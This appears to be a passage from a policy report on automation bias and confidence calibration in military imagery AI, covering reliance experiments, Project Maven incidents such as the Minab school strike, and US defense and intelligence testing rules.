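Warning people that a system is unreliable doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after such a warning. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, researchers tried to shape radiologists' attitudes toward AI beforehand, but the radiologists' decisions didn't differ significantly across the four groups. Radiologists with more experience of AI tools made about as many errors as those with less.

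General warnings don't show which answers are wrong. Training people to recognize particular errors may work better. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) taught 32 US intelligence analysts to tell photographs from AI-generated pictures in a 30-minute session that covered signs such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows.

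The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points after the training, but this is too high. Half the analysts saw one set of images before the training and a second set after it, while the other half saw the sets in reverse order. In this design, the regression term that produced the figure of 9 reflects how much harder one set was than the other. The paper's other estimates imply that accuracy rose from about 72 to 78 percent on one set and from 68 to 73 percent on the other, a gain of 5 or 6 points.

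That gain is still worthwhile for half an hour of training. However, the analysts had unlimited time, took the second test immediately after the training, and received no AI advice. The experiment shows that brief training can improve analysts' own judgments of images. It does not show that the improvement would last or that training makes analysts better at rejecting a model's mistakes.

### Making people judge first

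Another common remedy is to have people record their own answer before seeing the machine's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer. They adopted it 81.8 percent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9 percent when it was highest.

This pattern helps only if people know when they are right. People as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey would reject a lot of good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found over-reliance of about 35 percent and under-reliance of about 41 percent in the same group of users. A remedy that only makes people more skeptical could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

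Everyone in the two aircraft experiments also judged first, and some still followed wrong advice. None of these experiments compared judging first with seeing the advice immediately, so they can't show how many errors judging first prevents. It does leave a record of the analyst's initial answer, so a supervisor can count how often analysts switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's.

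Judging an image before seeing the software's answer takes time, and is impractical when the software is searching thousands of images, because analysts would have to look at all of them. An agency could still require it for identifications that might lead to a strike and for a random sample of the rest.

### Showing confidence only where it is reliable

The 1,000 invented vehicle reports used earlier to explain calibration also show how much the quality of a confidence score can matter to an analyst. Reports labeled 96 percent were right 78 percent of the time, those labeled 75 percent were right 65 percent of the time, and those labeled 55 percent were right 55 percent of the time.

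Suppose an analyst working alone would correctly identify 70 percent of the vehicles in each group. The analyst takes the model's displayed confidence literally and follows the model only when it is above 70 percent.

| What the analyst sees | When the analyst follows the model | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Never | 700 |
| "90%" on every report | Always | 695 |
| The original labels (96, 75 or 55%) | On the top two groups | 725 |
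| Corrected labels (78, 65 or 55%) | On the top group only | 740 |

The overconfident labels still help, because they steer the analyst away from the model's weakest answers, but corrected labels help more. The constant "90%" label is worse than no model, because it leads the analyst to accept every answer. The small model that Ferdous tested was close to this constant-label case, since its stated confidence hardly changed.

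The example is simplified, because haze that causes the model to make mistakes would probably affect the analyst too, and real people don't follow such a simple rule. But it supports hiding a model's confidence score in conditions where tests show that the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The display could instead show a warning that the model's confidence is unreliable for this kind of image. Clinicians in the chest X-ray study followed wrong advice despite a warning, which is a reason to test this one before relying on it. In the worst conditions, it may be safer to withhold the model's identification as well.

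## What is known from systems in military use

Experimenters know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept wrong advice. Outsiders can rarely do this for a war because they seldom learn what the software reported or what was on the ground. The fullest public record concerns Project Maven, the US program that began with drone video in 2017. That record comes from officials' speeches, news investigations and a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

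### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Maven because drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. According to the Modern War Institute, the first aim was to automate the processing, exploitation and dissemination of that video. In December 2017, after six months of work, the team sent its first product, an object detector for video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, to the Middle East (*Operationalizing Project Maven*, Trajectory Magazine).

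Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The Washington think tank CSIS traces this history in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and distinguishes two things that news reports often call "Maven." One is the whole program, which includes the models that detect objects. The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform, which puts those detections on a map with many other kinds of data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A report that "Maven" made a mistake could therefore mean that a detector mislabeled a truck or that the platform accurately displayed an old database entry.

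The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. By September 2026 it was in use at all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a speech that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with target detections already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

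Language models are a newer addition. According to CSIS, computer-vision models find and label objects, while language models answer questions, search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir has also shown detections from another company's AI passing into the platform, where a software agent could answer questions about them. This arrangement can lose information about uncertainty even without a vision-language model. If a detector marks fourteen vehicles with scores from 0.4 to 0.9 and the language model receives only the labels, it will write "fourteen vehicles" without indicating which are doubtful. CSIS does not say whether the language model receives the scores.

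The language model may also change. Anthropic's Claude has supplied these functions, but in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with the company over limits on the model's use and ordered contractors to remove it. Any record of Claude's calibration in this work would not apply to its replacement.

### Speed figures and accuracy figures

Officials have published far more about Maven's speed than about its errors. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 by the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that helped work out how to use the system. According to the assessment, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

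The accuracy figures are few and old. A week into combat trials in 2017, the ScanEagle detector was about 80 percent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building, according to Trajectory Magazine. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the 18th Airborne Corps's analysts correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. Telling a tank from other vehicles is harder than telling a vehicle from a building, so the drop from 80 to 60 percent doesn't mean that the software got worse.

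The 2024 figures are also ambiguous, because "correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time" could mean the share of real tanks that analysts found or the share of their "tank" labels that were right. If it means the share of tanks found, and if people and software miss tanks independently, analysts who look only at what the software marked would find about half of the tanks (0.60 × 0.84), fewer than either would find alone. The software can still search images that nobody would otherwise open. A Maxar executive told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's satellite images.

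CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since those exercises, but gives no newer recognition rate. It also argues that the platform speeds up targeting without losing rigor because people can check the labels. These checks may keep errors low, but the experiments on automation bias are a reason to measure the errors.

### The vehicle at Barisha

A correct detection can contribute to a disputed attack. For example, in October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 meters away, a farm worker named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Maven's software detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing both friends,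 Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

This account comes from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The Intercept ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

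On this account, the software worked as intended, because there was a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the error was the further judgment that the vehicle was a threat. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 for "vehicle" would not have shown who was inside. The detection may still have mattered a great deal, since without it the commander might never have known the vehicle was there.

The public usually does not even know which strikes used AI. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped find them. Airwars calls this the first such US statement about individual strikes. The statement came more than six years after Maven was first deployed.

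### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi makes a wider claim about Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 with models trained on thousands of hours of local drone video. Airwars had counted strikes there for years, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept article. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

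| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. Chance could also easily produce the change from one strike in seven to one in five in samples of this size.

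Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities," where strikes no longer had to meet an earlier "near certainty" standard. The looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll. Maven may also have contributed, for example by finding more targets, but the comparison can't separate the two causes. Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that firm conclusions are nearly impossible.

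The article's more modest claim is better supported. Shabibi writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures don't show a reduction in harm, but they also don't show that the software caused an increase.

### A thousand targets in a day

Use became much heavier during the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system. Other accounts count strike coordinates or suggested targets rather than targets struck. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, and that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside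 the platform, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

None of these numbers is a count of objects that software recognized in images. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a March 2026 talk by Stanley, who said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources. Some targets were fixed sites that had been in US databases for years. To judge how carefully people checked the suggestions, an outsider would need to know how many they rejected and how many of the accepted ones were wrong.

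Small error rates matter at high volume. Even if the label "almost certain," which means 95 to 99 percent under ICD 203, were perfectly calibrated and applied to 1,000 targets, between 10 and 50 of them would be wrong on average.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed there and at an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children. By June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighboring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base.

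Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the base. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

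Later reporting explained how the record stayed wrong for so long. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. By 2017, the school seems to have had separate entrances and walls that cut it off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN in July 2026 about repeated warnings to re-verify old target data.

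The images were good enough, and at least one person had read them correctly. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. None of this describes an image model mistaking a school for a barracks. A well-calibrated vision-language model might have detected the playground, but only if someone had given it a recent image and asked what the building was now.

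Maven still contributed to the failure, if Bloomberg's sources are right. The site went into the platform with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials said that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it isn't clear why. This is a form of automation bias called an omission error, since people took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Work on target lists that had taken hours now took minutes, which left less time to notice the mistake. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

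Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and Just Security reports that officials considered an error by an AI-assisted targeting system unlikely. Bloomberg's sources blamed overreliance on AI. These accounts are compatible, because people can rely too much on software that works as designed. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. All of these sources have a stake in who is blamed, and most are anonymous.

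An official report could settle much of this. According to lawmakers cited in a CNN article that Egypt Independent carried, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, but Central Command then held on to it. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections. The main public official finding comes from the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran. In September, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, having failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. A military has that duty whether a person or a program put the site on the target list.

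After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many they miss. Testers could find out by planting records they know are out of date. Some users had trusted a check that didn't exist, and users may trust the new one just as much until someone tests it.

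A clearer case of a model inventing something comes from 2026, when, according to CNN, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a flawed intelligence report prepared with AI. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that an analyst had wrongly identified the cargo as components related to nuclear weapons. According to Torpey, the analyst had used a chatbot that hallucinated the claim. No image was reportedly involved, but a vision-language model's false description of a ship's deck could enter a report in the same way.

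### Israel's systems in Gaza

The best-known Israeli systems mostly did not analyze overhead images. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on surveillance data such as their phone contacts. Another, called Where's Daddy?, tracked listed people and signaled when they reached home. A third, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike, but it is unclear how much its recommendations depended on software interpreting images. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

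+972's sources said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found about 90 percent correct. Even if accurate, that figure is an average for one cutoff. It doesn't show that nine in ten people given a score of 90 were militants, and lowering the cutoff to get more names would probably have lowered the accuracy.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, studied military AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran with Airwars. The institute's Heidy Khlaaf stresses in an interview that armed forces chain several algorithms together, so the flaws of one feed into the next (Democracy Now!, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, 2026). If four steps are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81 percent of the time. A confidence score from the last step won't reflect the earlier errors unless the developers designed it to.

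### Confidence scores in the field

Public accounts of Maven give little detail about how it handles confidence. CSIS describes potential targets appearing in a yellow box on the user's screen, where people review and validate the labels. It doesn't mention a probability beside the box, a minimum score for showing a box, or any comparison of scores with what the objects turned out to be. The military may well have all of these on its classified networks.

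If the platform saved each detection's score and the analyst's verdict from the validation step, an evaluator could draw a reliability diagram from thousands of cases. The diagram would show how well the scores match the analysts' verdicts, which may themselves be wrong.

Records of strikes would have a different flaw, because they include only the detections that people accepted. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 vehicles as missile launchers, each with a score of 0.9, and 800 of them are launchers. Analysts reject 150 of the 200 mistakes, and aircraft strike the other 850 vehicles. If investigators later identify every vehicle struck, they will find that 800 of the 850, or 94 percent, were launchers. The detector will look slightly underconfident, although it was right only 80 percent of the time. Launchers that it never marked won't appear in the records. A fair test needs a random sample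 of everything the detector examined, including what it left unmarked and what people rejected.

A rare public comparison of confidence and accuracy comes from an experiment rather than from operations. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a target-recognition program trained on images of a single missile taken at a slant by one sensor. On images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead by another sensor, its accuracy was about 25 percent, but its confidence stayed at about 90 percent. The Air Force could detect the gap because it knew where the missiles were.

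## What defense and intelligence AI policy requires

Since late 2024, US defense and intelligence officials have issued rules on how to test AI models, document them and hold people responsible for using them. The directive, test manual and law most relevant to imagery models don't require measuring a model's calibration or reporting the uncertainty in a particular answer. Some of their provisions come close to doing so, and officials could add calibration to several of them without Congress.

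These documents carry different weight. A directive or manual that says agencies "shall" or "must" do something is binding until someone changes or waives it. A guidebook is advisory, and agencies use a request for information only to learn what companies could supply.

### ICD 505 and the analytic standards

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), better known as ICD 505, is the intelligence agencies' general directive on AI. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed it on January 17, three days before President Trump took office. ODNI later made what it called technical amendments to reflect Trump's orders on diversity programs and related subjects. Most of the directive's duties are worded with "shall," so they bind the agencies, but ODNI announced in 2026 that it was reviewing all intelligence community policies.

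One clause of the directive requires agencies, "when relevant," to build and use AI in a way that lets their staff meet the analytic standards, including ICD 203. Those standards require an analyst to explain the uncertainty in a judgment. If the judgment rests on a model's identification of a vehicle as a T-72, the analyst can't explain that uncertainty well without knowing how often such identifications are wrong. On that reading, an agency breaks the directive if it hides a detector's scores or never checks a vision-language model's stated confidence.

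A program manager could reasonably read the clause more narrowly, because the sentence after it, which explains how to meet the requirement, covers only access to data and AI outputs. The words "when relevant" let the agency decide when the clause applies. Critics could cite the clause to demand calibration tests, but an inspector could not check compliance with it.

ODNI also requires agencies to keep testing their models for "unexpected performance shifts," at intervals each agency chooses. The directive doesn't define performance, so an agency could comply by tracking only accuracy. It would then miss an update that leaves a model right 80 percent of the time but raises its average stated confidence from 80 to 95 percent. Tracking calibration would reveal the 15-point gap.

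Agencies must tell recipients, "such as through a watermark," when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. They can omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security. In the garrison example, a second analyst could see from the label that software had identified the T-72, and would not mistake the identification for a colleague's judgment. But the same watermark would appear whether the image was sharp or hazy, so the analyst could not use it to judge how likely the identification is to be correct.

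People remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. The experiments on automation bias show that people who can reject wrong answers still accept many of them. Agencies must also audit their models, list them in a central registry and tell users how to give feedback on performance. This feedback could supply some of the data for a calibration check, but users mostly report mistakes they notice, and the check also requires the model's correct answers and the mistakes nobody noticed.

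According to The Washington Times (2024), Congress passed a law in December 2023 that directs the intelligence community to set minimum guidelines for the performance of AI models. ODNI's ICD 505 requires the community's chief AI officer to build a risk framework that includes the minimum practices the White House published in October 2024, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a calibration limit. An agency can waive the White House practices if it reports the waiver within three days.

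### The guidance on foundation models

ODNI's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use* (2024) sets separate rules for foundation models, which include vision-language models. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, says it was released in November 2024 and was the first guidance to apply the main executive order on intelligence collection to these models.

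The lawyers were concerned with privacy because companies train foundation models on huge amounts of data, some of it about Americans, and intelligence agencies may collect such information only under strict rules. The guidance therefore covers buying a model, changing it, and saving its output, but doesn't address calibration or uncertainty.

If an analyst asks a model to describe an image the agency already owns, a plain description normally doesn't count as new collection. If the model adds a claim the agency didn't have and the analyst saves it, the lawyers presume that the agency has collected information. That presumption depends on where the claim came from, so it would apply whether the claim is a fact or a hallucination.

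### Accreditation at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

The program most directly relevant to imagery models is NGA's pilot for Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM, which the agency announced in September 2024 (NGA, 2024). Reviewers would assess the "methodology and robustness" of how a program develops and tests its model. SpaceNews reported that the pilot would create guidelines for judging the performance and accuracy of computer vision models. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reported that the pilot would cover generative AI as well as older computer vision, and that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, hoped it would lead to common standards across the Defense Department.

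A review of methods can pass a badly calibrated model. A developer might use a large, well-labeled test set, keep careful records and measure accuracy in every kind of weather, yet never compare the model's confidence scores with how often it is correct. NGA's announcement doesn't list detailed criteria, so it's unclear from the announcement whether reviewers ask for that comparison.

By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to submit their computer vision models for a 90-day accreditation process, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation could help companies compete for government contracts, because buyers would regard the models as vetted for operational use. NGA could therefore get companies to measure calibration by making it a condition of accreditation, even without a binding rule.

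Accreditation could also make analysts less careful. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested were more willing to change their answers when they were told that their adviser was well tested. An analyst who sees that a model is accredited may assume that reviewers checked its confidence scores, such as the 0.92 beside a detection box, when they may have checked only how often its detections were correct.

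In March 2026, NGA asked industry for a tool that finds buildings, roads, power lines and other features in imagery and adds them to maps. Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026) reports that the tool must provide "confidence metrics to guide analysts" as they check and correct its work. NGA also sought accuracy of at least 90 percent, with a goal of 99 percent for some features.

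Confidence scores can help analysts find a tool's errors without being calibrated, but they must discriminate well between right and wrong results. Suppose the tool maps 50,000 buildings and gets 5,000 (10 percent) wrong, and analysts have time to check 5,000. If the errors have the lowest scores, analysts who check the lowest-scoring buildings first will find nearly all of them, whether those scores are 0.2 or 0.8. If the scores can't separate right from wrong, the analysts will find only about 500. Calibration would matter if someone later used a score as the probability that a particular building was a barracks.

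This was a request for information, so NGA didn't have to buy anything and companies didn't have to meet the figures. It does show that the agency considers it normal to ask for a confidence score when software produces a map, and a written description of an image carries at least as much risk of error.

### The operational test manual

The Defense Department tests new systems in two main stages. Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix problems, and operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* sets the rules for operational testing. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers AI in systems that the department acquires.

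The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI" or other advanced types, though the department intends to add them when test methods mature. It covers object detectors, which learn from labeled examples, but not vision-language models that write their answers, so the newer and less understood models face fewer written test requirements.

Even for detectors, the manual doesn't require a calibration test. The test strategy must include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and explain how testers will choose others to suit the mission. Suppose two detectors mark the same 1,000 vehicles as tanks and are right about the same 900, but one gives every detection a score of 0.99 and the other gives every detection 0.90. They have identical precision and recall, but only the second is calibrated. A test team could add expected calibration error as an extra measure,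 but it could also comply without it.

The manual's rules on data would make a calibration test much more credible. Testers must keep a set of examples that developers never see and that shares nothing with the training data. The set should represent real operations and include inputs unlike those the model learned from, because a model can be well calibrated on familiar datasets and overconfident on new ones, as the tests on overhead images showed. It may contain real images, synthetic ones or both. The labels on synthetic images are certain, but the images may not reproduce the haze and clutter that make a real vehicle hard to identify.

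Testers must also assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The manual lists "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" among the things to evaluate. Here "confidence" means the user's trust, so a test report could rate it highly even if no one had examined the model's confidence scores.

The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is independent of the program managers whose systems it assesses. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called some of the office's functions redundant and ordered it cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The order left fewer people to review test plans while the department was buying more AI.

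### Advice for developmental testers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is more explicit about uncertainty, but it is advisory. In a table based on work by the department's AI office, it suggests that testers "compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information provided" with what users need in different operating conditions. A test team could follow that suggestion for the garrison by checking whether a detector's confidence scores fall along with its accuracy in haze.

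The same table recommends measuring a different kind of calibration, that of a user's trust, which is well calibrated when the user's reliance on the system matches the system's performance. The model in the earlier example is right about 95 percent of vehicles in clear images and 65 percent in hazy ones. A crew that knows only its overall accuracy of 80 percent will trust it too little in clear weather and too much in haze. To calibrate its trust, the crew needs either a score that changes with the image or a rule about which images to check.

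For classifiers, the guidebook explains accuracy, precision, recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall), and the ROC curve, and it warns against relying on accuracy alone. A model that always predicts no terrorist attack would be "99.99999 percent accurate" but useless. The guidebook also recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, since small changes in an input can cause large changes in a model's output. Average calibration error has the same weakness as average performance, because a model can have a low average error and still be badly overconfident about decoys.

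The guidebook offers little yet on models that write text. It describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves emerging issues to future editions. It notes the difficulty that people use these models for tasks their developers never trained them to do. A detector's list of classes limits what a tester has to check, but an analyst can ask a vision-language model almost anything about an image. A model that is well calibrated when identifying a vehicle may still be poorly calibrated when judging whether a battalion has returned.

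### The January 2026 strategy

In a January 9 memo setting out the Department of War's current AI strategy, Hegseth orders officials to make the military "AI-first" and to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The AI office must treat meeting this deadline as a primary criterion when it buys models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that don't come from a statute.

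Officials must "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification," contracting, hiring and other policies that slow fielding. This could mean removing obstacles that delay testing, or treating testing itself as an obstacle. Under the first reading, officials would speed up a calibration test, but under the second, a program manager would have a reason to ask the board to waive it.

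The memo doesn't mention calibration or uncertainty. It requires measures of AI deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and ties future funding mainly to the last two. An overconfident model could score well on usage, since people tend to follow advice that sounds certain. Measures of mission impact could in principle include wrong identifications, but only those that someone had detected.

Hegseth also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. The memo uses the term to mean that a model is free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which would also rule out a model that reports 95 percent confidence in answers that are right 60 percent of the time. Officials who write the benchmarks could include calibration, but the order doesn't require it.

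Critics have focused on ethics. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy doesn't mention ethical use, while the older preference for meaningful human control remains official policy. Commanders could interpret that combination in different ways. The test manual still lists the department's five ethical principles, including reliability, so the two documents give testers different guidance.

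### Section 1533 and the renamed AI office

Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires a team from across the Defense Department to write a common framework for assessing AI models (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The framework must include "standards for the performance of artificial intelligence models," testing procedures, documentation rules and methods for checking models over time. Calibration isn't on the list, but the team may add other elements it considers appropriate.

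The law sets four deadlines:

- the team had to be in place by June 1, 2026;
- the department must name lead organizations for different uses of AI by January 1, 2027;
- the team must finish the framework by June 1, 2027;
- the department must assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028.

The department must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step. The section doesn't require a public report, so outsiders may not learn what standards the team chose.

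A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, be in operational use and be tied to an important information system. The Maven Smart System, with tens of thousands of users, easily meets the first requirement. A specialized vision-language model that 200 imagery analysts use to pick out missile launchers would fail it, however serious the model's mistakes, so the deadline for assessing major systems wouldn't apply. The law still tells the team to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, which would favor strict tests for such a model.

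The timetable also fits poorly with the 2026 strategy. If the department installs new models within a month of their release, the models in use when the team finishes the framework may be replaced before assessors evaluate them. An assessment of one version's calibration wouldn't apply to the next, because training can change accuracy and confidence by different amounts. The framework would need to specify tests for updates as well as for the original model.

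The law puts the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in charge of the team. On November 13, 2026, the department renamed that official's office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. The new name doesn't signal a technical advance or change existing AI rules, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

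The office has become harder for outsiders to follow. Its new website names only two officials, and in November spokespeople wouldn't confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, Vincent reports. Savan Kong, a former Defense Department official, told her that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." Whoever runs Maven would probably have a say in whether analysts see a detection's score and whether anyone checks the scores against later evidence.

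### Status of each document

| Document | Status | Covers vision-language models? | Nearest provision to calibration or reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI's ICD 505 | Binding on intelligence agencies | Yes | AI must help analysts meet ICD 203 "when relevant" |
| ODNI's interim guidance | Interim guidance on existing law | Yes | None |
| NGA's accreditation | Companies apply by invitation | The 2024 pilot included generative AI | Review of development and test methods |
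| Defence Blog's account of NGA's mapping request | Request for information | Not specified | Confidence metrics for analysts |
| Department of Defense test manual | Binding | No | Accuracy, precision, recall and measures chosen for the mission |
| Department of Defense guidebook | Advice | Briefly | Compare uncertainty with users' needs |
| Department of War strategy | Binding orders to officials | Yes | Benchmarks for "objectivity" |
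| U.S. Congress, section 1533 | Law | Yes | Performance standards, due June 2027 |

The status column matters because the Barrier Removal Board could waive a calibration test that existed only in a department manual, but not one that Congress had written into law. Section 1533 lets the team decide what the standards contain, so a calibration requirement in them might still count as the department's own choice, and the board could then waive it.

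### Reports that cross borders

Allies that receive American imagery reports depend on these rules too. A British or NATO analyst should also learn when AI produced the data, unless an exception applies, because ICD 505 doesn't limit the AI label to American recipients. ODNI also directs the intelligence community's chief AI officer to make AI systems work with those of foreign partners. A shared label would prevent an ally from mistaking a model's answer for an independent human reading, but it wouldn't show how reliable that answer was.

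Allied governments have also made broad commitments. The British defense ministry's 2022 principles call for the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs, and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how its staff should apply them. NATO's 2021 principles call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Neither set of principles names a calibration measure. Even if the allies shared a calibration test, they would have to agree on how to word probabilities, because their scales differ.

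### The case for speed and the case for independent testing

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Department of War memo adds that the military can't rely on models that are months or years old. It says small teams should put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Officials at NGA also feel pressure to move quickly. According to SpaceNews, deputy director Brett Markham told a conference in May 2026 that the agency wants to get some information to analysts in minutes instead of hours.

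The evidence on calibration gives some support to this argument against waiting. On one set of college-level questions, o3's calibration error was about a seventh of GPT-4.1's, although OpenAI released both in the same month. An agency that spent a year approving GPT-4.1 would have left its analysts with much less trustworthy confidence figures than o3 could have given them.

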